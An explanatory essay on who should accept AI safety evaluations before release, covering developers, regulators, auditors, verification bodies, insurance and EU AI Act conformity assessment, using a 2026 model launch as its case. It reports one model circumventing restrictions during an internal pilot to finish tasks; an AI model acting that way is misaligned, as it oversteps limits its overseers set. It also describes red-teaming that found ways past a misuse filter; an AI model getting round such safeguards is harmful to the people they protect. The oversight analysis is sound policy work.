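# Who must accept an AI safety evaluation before a system is released

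## What it means to accept a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation of an AI system consists of tests and analyses of what the system can do, what it tends to do and what people could make it do, along with the evaluators' conclusions. Companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, usually run such evaluations before release. Accepting an evaluation means judging that the evidence is sufficient and the remaining risk is tolerable. Some person or body has to make this judgement, because the results alone do not determine whether the system should be released. The developer, a government, an independent auditor or the people who bear the risk could make it, and in practice several of them are often involved.

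A launch in June 2026 illustrates the judgement involved. On 9 June the US developer Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results published with the launch, the model without safeguards wrote a full working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for the company's previous public model, Claude Opus 4.8. The test set-up left out some of the browser's own defences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, judged the new model capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it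 was inside them.

Anthropic responded with a two-stage filter. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the request. On most of the company's products, blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic tested the filter with an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and start again whenever it was blocked. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8. In a public contest, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts on a similar filter fitted to Opus 4.8 and found only two ways through, each of which worked for a single task. The UK institute's testers had more success. Within a few hours they had a method that worked on single questions, and after about two more days they had extended it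 to some multi-step attacks. They were still at work on the day of the launch.

The filter greatly reduced the danger but did not remove it, so somebody had to judge whether the remaining danger was acceptable. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

### Testing, reviewing, accepting, permitting

Running an evaluation means designing the tasks, testing the model on them and recording what happens. Anthropic did most of this itself and brought in outside testers for part of it.

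A reviewer asks whether those tests can support the conclusions people want to draw from them. A reviewer of the public contest would notice that participants could not use automated tools to attack the model, could not rewind a conversation after a block, and faced a filter that was similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Anthropic, to its credit, lists all of these caveats, but disclosing them does not replace a second person's judgment of how much they matter.

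After an evaluation, a named party accepts it by deciding that the evidence is good enough, despite its gaps. At Anthropic, subject-matter experts write up the findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "ultimate determination" of how a new model changes the company's standing analysis of risk. Results from outside testers "contribute" to the launch decision, but the testers do not make it, so the UK institute's name in the document does not mean that the institute approved anything.

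Permitting release means removing the last legal or organisational obstacle to it. Anthropic's own acceptance was enough to release Fable 5, but not to keep it available. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company shut off both models three days later, after the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them. The ban was over what the law firm Greenberg Traurig described as a possible way round the safeguards and Anthropic called a narrow issue.

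Other industries have long made similar distinctions. *Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for checking products, defines testing as determining a characteristic of a product by a set procedure, review as considering whether the testing was suitable and adequate, and a decision as the conclusion that the product has or has not met stated requirements. These terms fit AI imperfectly, because a decision presupposes stated requirements, and for frontier models there often are none.

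### Why agreement on the facts is not enough

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The University of York's *Risk acceptance*, guidance on regulating robots and autonomous systems, states that approval requires the approving bodies to accept this risk. Tests help estimate how large the risk is, but they can't determine how much of it people should accept.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart two reasonable parties can end up. Suppose a developer and a government agency read the same results and agree on the probability *p* that the system is dangerous after all. Letting a dangerous system through, a false acceptance, costs *A*. Holding back a system that is safe enough, a false rejection, costs *R*. Releasing then has an expected cost of *p* × *A*, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Release is the better choice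 when

*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If the developer thinks a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, it will release the system whenever *p* is below 10 per cent. If the agency thinks a false acceptance is 99 times as bad, it will approve release only when *p* is below 1 per cent. So if both believe that *p* is 3 per cent, the developer will favour release and the agency will oppose it, even though they agree on the facts.

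Real disputes mix the two sorts of disagreement, and it can be hard to tell them apart. For example, 5 per cent of hacking tasks got past Fable 5's filter. Anthropic judged that this did not point to a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had innocent uses as well as harmful ones. A stricter reader could accept all of this and still want a lower figure before the public got access. Lowering the figure can also mean blocking harmless requests. For the successor model in September, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" and accepted that its filter would go on blocking some of these requests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

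### Acceptance criteria and safety cases

Acceptance criteria can constrain the judgement. They are thresholds that someone sets before the results come in and then compares with the residual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the classic examples, from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators must also bring safety risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so a merely tolerable risk is not enough. It also matters who sets the threshold. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets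 the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

Frontier AI has little of this kind. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards once a model reaches them. Reaching a threshold shows that harm has become possible, but not how likely it is. That also depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The threshold determines when the company has to make this decision, but whoever makes it must judge what counts as sufficient. Anthropic's cyber threshold had even less influence in June. Mythos 5 fell in the lower of the company's two risk tiers, but Anthropic added the filter anyway because it was worried about the test scores.

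Many developers also measure a new model against a baseline instead of an absolute limit, an approach called marginal risk. Anthropic used this approach when it concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, because a filter hands such requests to Opus 4.8. That conclusion depends on the filter working, and it offers little reassurance if Opus 4.8 was itself unsafe. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline keeps moving, each step can look harmless while the total risk rises.

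Developers typically judge the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and the model's own behaviour separately. There is no settled method for combining these verdicts, or even agreement on whether one unacceptable risk should block the release. On novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its June model as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on a criterion that the rating does not include.

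A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It tries to set out every step of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to one. It makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's list of threats is sufficient. Another, that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment is very unlikely, has four sub-claims, including one that draws on experience with earlier models and one that draws on tests of the current ones.

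A safety case lets anyone who must accept the result tie a doubt to a specific claim. A reviewer who thinks the list of threats is incomplete can challenge the claim that it is complete, then work out how much of the rest of the argument depends on it. But Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits a technology that changes as quickly as AI. Engineers designed safety cases for mature systems with well-understood hazards, and a well-built argument about the known dangers may create false confidence about the unknown ones. The developer writes the safety case, and the method does not settle who has to find it convincing.

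### First, second and third parties

The usual way to sort the candidates is by their relation to the product. A first party makes or supplies it. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest. ISO/IEC also counts an outside consultant as a first party if the consultant acts for the maker and under its control. It includes regulators that protect consumers and the public among the second parties, because they represent users' interests. On that reading, a state institute that tests models on the public's behalf is closer to a second party than to a third party.

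Control is therefore what matters, and it comes in degrees. In June, Anthropic directed several outside firms to a set of example tasks and mostly gave them a variant of Opus 4.8 to attack. The UK institute received the final version of Fable 5's safeguards and tested them at its own discretion. Supplying the tasks does not amount to controlling the findings, so the firms may well qualify as third parties, but they had less freedom than the institute to test things they had not been asked to test. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence (freedom from another's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). A testing firm that hopes for another contract can be independent without being impartial.

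Several terms for outside checks build on these distinctions:

- An **audit** gathers information about a product, process or organisation and evaluates it objectively against requirements that exist before the audit begins.
- **Certification** is a third party's written statement that the product, process or organisation meets those requirements. When the maker issues the statement itself, the term is declaration.
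- **Accreditation** is formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. It concerns the checker and not the product.
- A **licence** is permission from a public authority, without which the activity is unlawful.

A certificate can be a condition for a licence but does not replace one. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity provides no legal guarantee in itself.

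### The forms a party's role can take

Saying that a government or an auditor should be "involved" in release decisions leaves its role mostly undefined. Forms of involvement differ most in what happens when that party does nothing and when it says no.

| Form of role | What the party does | If it does nothing | If it says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gives an opinion on the evidence | Release goes ahead | The developer may release anyway |
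| Notification | Receives the evidence from the developer | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead, unless the party has some other power |
| Power to object | Has a fixed time in which to stop the release | Release goes ahead when the time runs out | No release |
| Required signature | Must consent before release | No release | No release |
| Power to recall | Can order the system's withdrawal after release | The system stays available | The developer must withdraw it |

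OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders that makes recommendations on safeguards, has an advisory role. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to notification, since developers give their reasons for deployment in a report on the model. Only a required signature is full approval. An overworked agency holds up every release if it must sign, but lets every release through if it only has the power to object, even though that power looks almost as strong.

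### What counts as release

All of these roles are tied to the moment of release, which is hard to identify for AI systems. Anthropic's strongest models reached users in stages. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reported that an early version of Mythos went to about 150 organisations from April 2026, effectively as a limited preview. General access followed in June, with the filter. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone could use the current Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for the less restricted Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, so a party accepts a combination of model, safeguards and users.

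The combination can also change after acceptance. By 11 June, two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic had changed the behaviour of the safeguard that limits help with building rival frontier models. Anyone who signed off on the 9 June version would have approved a slightly different product from the one available on 11 June.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's external filters. Whoever accepts such a release therefore has to judge how the model behaves without those filters. If Anthropic had published the weights in June, the relevant figure would have been the 88.4 per cent of successful Firefox exploits, not the 5 per cent of tasks that got past the filter.

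Use inside the company is at the other end, and many people would not call it release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so, and that some researchers suspect the companies have hardly any internal rules for it. The risks begin before the public launch. During the internal pilot of Mythos 5, Anthropic caught the model circumventing restrictions to finish its tasks. The company's August risk report describes a review before internal deployment and discusses the coverage of unreleased models, but a law that applies only once a system reaches the public leaves the decision to deploy internally to the developer alone.

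## Arguments for and against each possible decider

### The developer

Unless a law or contract gives someone else a say, the company that built a model decides when to release it. There is a reasonable case for keeping this arrangement. The developer's staff trained the model, know which tests they ran and which they dropped, and can examine its inner workings, while outsiders depend on the access the company gives them. The staff also know the drawbacks of each safeguard. For example, outsiders would find it hard to judge Anthropic's wider safety margin in September without seeing how customers use the product.

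Knowledge alone gives a company no reason to be careful, so the better version of the argument adds liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. In its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank, argued that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies, which are often best placed to find cost-effective ones. A court only has to work out who caused the damage and how much it came to after the fact, while a rule-writer has to guess the right precaution in advance. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

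But developers keep the revenue from an early launch, while most of the harm from a serious accident falls on other people, and no company can pay out more than it is worth. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would do five times as much damage as the developer could ever pay for. The developer then has a financial reason to count only a fifth of the damage. If a false acceptance is really 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the company should hold back any system with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, but if it counts only a fifth of the damage, it will favour release up to about 4.8 per cent. In the earlier example, where the chance was 3 per cent, it would launch even if it agreed with the government about both the probability and the damage.

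Victims also have to win their cases before anyone pays, and plaintiffs have had little success in court against technology companies, according to *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025).

A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a common comparison with other industries, pointing out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly and that drug companies don't have the final say on their own trials. Boeing is a weak example of outside review, because the US aviation regulator relied heavily on the company to certify its own work before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, but that history gives little support to leaving the decision to the maker.

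These objections are to the developer deciding alone. Defenders of the developer can concede them and still argue that it must accept the evidence before anyone else signs, because no outsider will know as much about what the tests left out.

### A regulator

A government agency can hold every company to the same rule. A developer that spends another month on testing may lose customers to rivals that don't, and a shared rule removes that disadvantage. The agency also has public authority, because voters can replace the politicians who appoint its leaders.

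In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketches how a "release gate" could develop from existing practice. Companies first share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies such as state AI safety institutes then run tests too, with structured access to the model and perhaps to its weights. In time, the regulator uses this evidence to decide whether to authorise release. If the tests do not show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

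Sharma thinks governments at best lack the agility and expertise to deal with AI on their own, and at worst come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem known as capture. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed US framework under which CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI models, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a launch, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. If it had too few staff, developers would be doing little more than notifying it of a release.

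An agency may give false acceptances too much weight, just as a developer gives them too little. An official who approves a dangerous model will have to explain it in public, while few people will notice a useful model that arrived six months late. A government can also withhold approval from a company it dislikes, and vague grounds for refusal make that easier. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the US administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

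Most of these complaints are about how a government sets up and runs an agency, which it can change. The UK AI Security Institute found its first way past Fable 5's filter in only a few hours, so a government can hire people who are good at this work. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make abuse harder, though not impossible.

Sharma would rather require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. The engineers would develop technical and ethical standards together and police their own profession. An engineer who refused to sign off on a bad system could then point to professional rules, but the developer would still pay that engineer's salary.

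### An independent auditor

An outside auditor has no model to sell, and it can read material that a company has good reason not to publish, such as the details of a working attack, and tell everyone else whether the company's claims are sound. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise (*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026). It also warns that even experts find it hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they want to measure.

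In March 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA published a report on the comments it had gathered about AI accountability. Two chapters, *Independent Evaluations* (2024) and *Required Evaluations* (2024), show that commenters disagreed about whether evaluations should be independent of developers. The engineers' association IEEE called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest", and the union federation AFL-CIO considered voluntary evaluations insufficient. The industry group TechNet thought it premature to require outside audits, and the Developers Alliance wanted companies to assess their own risks. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the Certification Working Group considered such costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. BSA, a software industry group, argued that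 companies would look less hard for problems if they had to publish their internal assessments.

NTIA found internal evaluations more mature than external ones at the time, but doubted that they would be enough, because organisations may judge themselves more leniently. OpenAI told NTIA that voluntary commitments should be enough for matters such as testing before deployment. By September 2026, however, a top OpenAI executive had endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

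One commenter, Farley, argued that even with compulsory audits, any market pressure on auditors would probably favour lax ones, so the government would have to protect auditors' independence. According to Tech Policy Press, many assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend financially on the companies whose products they evaluate.

A developer can influence an evaluator without paying it, because an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, and finds that they do not address this problem. The rules cover whether an evaluator works for an AI company, but not recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. These gaps do not prove that anyone has skewed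 a verdict, but they make it hard for an outsider to rule that out.

The standard remedy is to stop the company from choosing and paying its own auditor. A public body could collect a levy from developers and assign the auditors, much as researchers did in a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law would also have to guarantee the auditors access to the models.

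Even then, an auditor may examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Readers of an audit need to know how extensive it was, and the proposed graded AI Assurance Levels are meant to show this.

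### The people who bear the risk

If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if they have never used the model, and they get no share of the developer's revenue. That gives them a strong claim to a say in whether the risk is tolerable. In its comments to NTIA, Global Partners Digital wanted potentially affected groups to help identify risks, judge how severe and likely they are, and develop ways of preventing harm. NTIA's list of things an audit should check includes whether the developer or deployer adequately sought the views of workers, consumers and communities, but asking for their views gives them only an advisory role.

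Deciding who should have a vote is much harder. Misuse of a general-purpose model could hurt almost anyone, including people in countries where the developer has no office. These people also want different things. A patient waiting for a new drug may want a model with strong biology skills released as soon as possible, while someone who worries about engineered diseases may not want it released at all. If everyone had to consent, any faction could block a release, but a majority vote would let people who expect to gain impose the risk on people who don't.

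Democracies face this problem all the time and deal with it through representatives, such as elected legislators, consumer bodies or panels of citizens. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue that governments are avoiding that responsibility in AI by leaving hard choices to private standards bodies. They call the result a democratic deficit.

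Hadfield and Clark compare AI standards with those for steamboat boilers. A private institute could write boiler safety standards in 1836 without much public debate, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. There is no such agreement about what makes an AI system biased. Yet ISO, the international standards body, has published a document that offers statistical measures of bias, while elsewhere courts and specialised regulators decide what counts as bias by legal analysis. Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. Hadfield and Clark also had to pay about $2,500 to read the fourteen AI standards ISO had produced by summer 2022. They think more open committees would not solve the problem, because the choices are political and private bodies should not make them.

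### Regulatory markets

Their remedy divides the work. The government decides what results it wants, and private firms compete to find ways of achieving and checking them. An earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), set out the basic scheme. The later article works through an example, the danger that someone uses a frontier model to help make a biological weapon:

1. The government announces when it will start to license red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, and sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one.
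2. It sets up an expert group to judge applicants for a licence. Their work must justify "high confidence" that even state-of-the-art attacks could not get a model to help non-state groups produce certain toxins.
3. Developers compare the licensed companies, choose one and pay it. They can switch later.
4. The chosen company acts as a private regulator. It runs its tests and can impose requirements on the developer, under powers that come from the contract and the government.
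5. The expert group keeps checking each private regulator's results. It can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

The private regulator decides whether to accept the evidence about a model, and the government licenses the private regulator. Private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but they are not supposed to compete on safety, because the licence sets the minimum they must deliver.

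Hadfield and Clark want a market of private regulators because they think testing technology has to improve as fast as AI does. They think this takes investors willing to lose money on ideas that fail, and they doubt governments are good at such bets. Private regulators could also work across borders. In one of their examples, seven firms check facial recognition systems in different ways, one of them with jury-like panels. One country licenses all seven, while another distrusts the panels and licenses only the other six. A company can enter both markets by using any one of those six, although the countries never agreed on a common rule.

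The scheme fits frontier AI less well than it fits, say, facial recognition. Hadfield and Clark admit that a competitive market of regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. One advantage they claim is that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But only a handful of large companies develop frontier AI, so an agency might have as many regulators to supervise as it would developers.

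Private regulators might also help their customers cheat. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence, and on rivals with an interest in exposing cheats, to prevent this, but they concede that neither works unless the government will pay for oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis were legally protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game theory study, concludes that regulatory markets can improve safety if the incentives keep private regulators vigilant. Its model assumes that the government is strong enough to make every AI company use a regulator, which is a large part of what critics doubt.

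It is also unclear how much the scheme reduces the democratic deficit. In the weapons example, the expert group decides what counts as "high confidence", and therefore how much risk everyone else will bear. An elected government appoints the group, but voters may find the group's decisions nearly as hard to follow as those of a standards committee.

### Independent verification organisations

Several US legislators have taken up a closely related idea, in which the state licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check developers. LawAI traces the history in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers. The policy writer Dean Ball argued for a version he compared to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

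Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the basic model, in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers volunteer for the check and get a mark of trust and "legal clarity" in return. Under California's failed SB 813, the legal reward would have been large, since developers who met an accredited private body's standards could have earned a shield against liability for harm. Connecticut has passed a pilot for up to five IVOs, whose certificates will help a company in court but not fully protect it.

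A liability shield weakens the financial pressure that made the developer a plausible decider, so the public has to rely more heavily on the independent verification organization (IVO).

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest companies. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). An Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee the IVOs, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors. Applicants would have to show technical qualifications and independence from the AI industry, and an IVO could lose its licence for a material misrepresentation or for losing that independence. "Very large" developers would have to retain an IVO, which would audit how the company manages risk and report to federal overseers.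 PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, describes these developers as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.

Supporters describe different standards for the audit. The foundation would have the auditor certify that a company complies with its own published framework, while Fathom emphasises a single public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". A company that writes its own framework has already decided how much risk is tolerable, and an auditor who only checks compliance cannot reopen that decision. With a public standard, someone outside the company must decide what "adequate" means. In both cases, auditing risk management is different from requiring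 a signature on each release.

### Who chooses the referee, and would insurance be better?

LawAI's main objection is that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them. An IVO that refuses to certify a developer may lose that customer to a more lenient competitor, and other developers will notice. This gives IVOs a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. Because there are only a few very large developers, losing one could cost an IVO much of its income.

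LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance for the harm a model might cause before releasing it. The insurer would examine the evidence and set a price, and it could demand more safeguards or refuse cover. Developers would choose and pay their insurer, as they would an IVO, but the insurer would have a financial reason to be strict because it would pay part of the damages if a model it insured caused harm.

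Insurers might do some things better than developers, such as paying for safety work that benefits the entire industry. A blog post for LawAI argues that they could do this, using fire insurance as a comparison. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, whereas a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house. The post's author works for an AI insurance firm and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound as long as the insurer can estimate the risk.

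Insurers would find it very difficult to price the risk of rare catastrophes. To cover the expected loss from a $100 billion catastrophe, an insurer needs $100 million a year if the annual chance is one in 1,000, but $1 billion if it is one in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help it tell which chance is right, because that would happen 99 per cent of the time in the first case and 90 per cent in the second. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, insurers lack sophisticated models of frontier AI risk, and without accurate ones they can't effectively reward good behaviour.

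Some insurers have responded by declining to cover AI. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the think tank CSIS describes a wave of standard exclusion clauses. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing figures, and a government backstop, modelled on the one for US nuclear power, for losses too large for the private market. A backstop would make insurance easier to buy, but it would weaken the argument for putting insurers in charge, because an insurer has less reason to prevent disasters that the government would pay for. A similar problem arises without a backstop. Like the developer, the insurer is judgment-proof beyond a certain point, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times larger.

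Two proposals try to put more money at risk. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a mutual insurer through which frontier companies would cover each other's losses, enforce common standards and review each other's accidents. Each company would have a reason to complain about a careless member, although rivals might agree to go easy on one another. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors give money to a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a regular fee. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the money goes towards the losses instead of back to the investors. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a licence. Because the money is set aside in advance, it is available even if the developer goes bankrupt, but investors, like insurers,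 have to guess the unknown probability of a catastrophe.

Fathom answers the referee objection by pointing out that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO whose work does not hold up in practice, so a lenient IVO would risk its whole business to keep one customer. This answer is good for failures that come to light often and early, but much weaker for rare catastrophes, because a careless IVO could go for years without a visible failure, just as an insurer could charge too little for years without paying a large claim.

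Supporters of IVOs can better answer LawAI's objection, which is to who chooses and pays the IVO, by changing those arrangements. A legislature could keep private verification but have the licensing agency assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a common fund. Insurers would still need competent inspectors, and CSIS recommends licensing IVOs alongside its insurance measures. Insurance makes more sense as a supplement to IVOs than as a replacement, at least until someone can price the risk of the catastrophes that worry people most.

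### Combining signatures

Every candidate has a serious weakness, so one option is to require several of them to accept the evaluation. Whether this helps depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer, an auditor and a regulator each miss a dangerous flaw 30 per cent of the time and wrongly block a safe system 10 per cent of the time.

Suppose each of three deciders misses the flaw in 30 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring all three to approve a release then lets through 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent of dangerous systems. It also blocks 27.1 per cent of safe systems, because all three approve a safe one only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 per cent of the time. Requiring only two approvals reduces the share of safe systems blocked to 2.8 per cent but raises the share of dangerous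 systems released to 21.6 per cent.

Suppose all three reviewers rely on one test that the developer ran, and that the test misses the flaw 20 per cent of the time. In those cases, all three accept. In the other 80 per cent, they make independent mistakes as before. Even if release requires all three to accept, the false acceptance rate is about 22 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027).

| Rule | Dangerous system released | Safe system held back |
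|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, independent evidence | 30% | 10% |
| Two of three, independent evidence | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three, independent evidence | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| All three, one shared test | about 22% | 27.1% |

The last row assumes that the shared test does not change how reviewers treat safe systems.

Whether to require acceptance from all three reviewers or only two depends on how much worse people consider a false acceptance than a false rejection. If there is a 3 per cent chance that the system is dangerous, requiring all three is better only when a false acceptance is more than about 42 times as bad. The developer in the earlier example, who put the ratio at nine, would therefore want two signatures, while the agency, which put it at 99, would want all three.

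Adding reviewers helps little when they all rely on the same test. A fourth reviewer would lower false acceptances only from about 22 to 20.6 per cent, while raising false rejections from 27.1 to 34.4 per cent. However many reviewers relied on that test, false acceptances could not fall below 20 per cent. A second test with the same miss rate would help far more if it failed independently of the first. With three reviewers who saw both results, false acceptances would fall to about 6.6 per cent. However, the second test might raise false alarms, and truly independent tests are hard to find. The UK institute's work in June was closer to an independent test than the work of the firms that started from Anthropic's example tasks, so it was more likely to catch something that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

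## What laws require before release

Few laws require more than one party to accept the safety evidence for an AI system before its release. In the European Union, California and New York, only the developer of a frontier model must accept that evidence before launch. Outside bodies must approve some narrower AI systems in the EU, and in China the state reviews public chatbots before they launch.

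### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly by their use, and it classes two groups as high-risk. Annex I covers AI that works as a safety component in a product the EU already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer, or "provider" in the Act, must meet requirements on matters such as training data, human oversight and cybersecurity, and complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets them.

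Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to reduce residual risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical threshold and does not specify who decides. In practice, whoever carries out the conformity assessment decides, and the Act provides two procedures for that assessment.

Under internal control, the procedure in Annex VI, the provider assesses its own system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks that its quality management follows the Act, reviews its technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies its design and development process. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The authorities can ask for the documents later, but nobody outside the company has to read them before the system goes on sale.

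The other procedure involves a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider submits its documentation and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. The notified body can have full access to the training and test data where it needs them, and it can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests are not satisfactory, the body must run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has tried every other reasonable way of checking and given reasons for the request.

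The provider needs the notified body's approval, and the body can run its own tests before deciding. It then either issues a certificate or refuses one and gives detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The same body reviews later changes that could affect compliance and periodically audits the provider's quality management.

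### Which systems need an outside signature

Most high-risk uses do not need an outside assessment under the EU AI Act. Article 43 prescribes internal control for seven of the eight categories in Annex III. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* lists the seven as employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and critical infrastructure. Under internal control, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants or assisting judges decides for itself whether the software meets the requirements.

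The eighth category is biometrics, which includes remote face recognition and systems that infer people's emotions. For these systems, the procedure depends on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards, technical standards written by the European standards organisations at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a system built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider that has fully applied the relevant standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. A provider must go to a notified body if the standards do not exist or it has applied only part of them, unless it follows common specifications, which the Commission can issue as a substitute.

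The rule makes sense if a good standard leaves little to judge. A company that follows a detailed test procedure has less room to judge its own product leniently than one that defines "accurate" itself. But the rule also gives the people who write the standard a share in the acceptance decision, because they settle in advance much of what a notified body would otherwise consider.

Providers can normally choose their notified body. But when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so the assessor and the customer are both part of the state.

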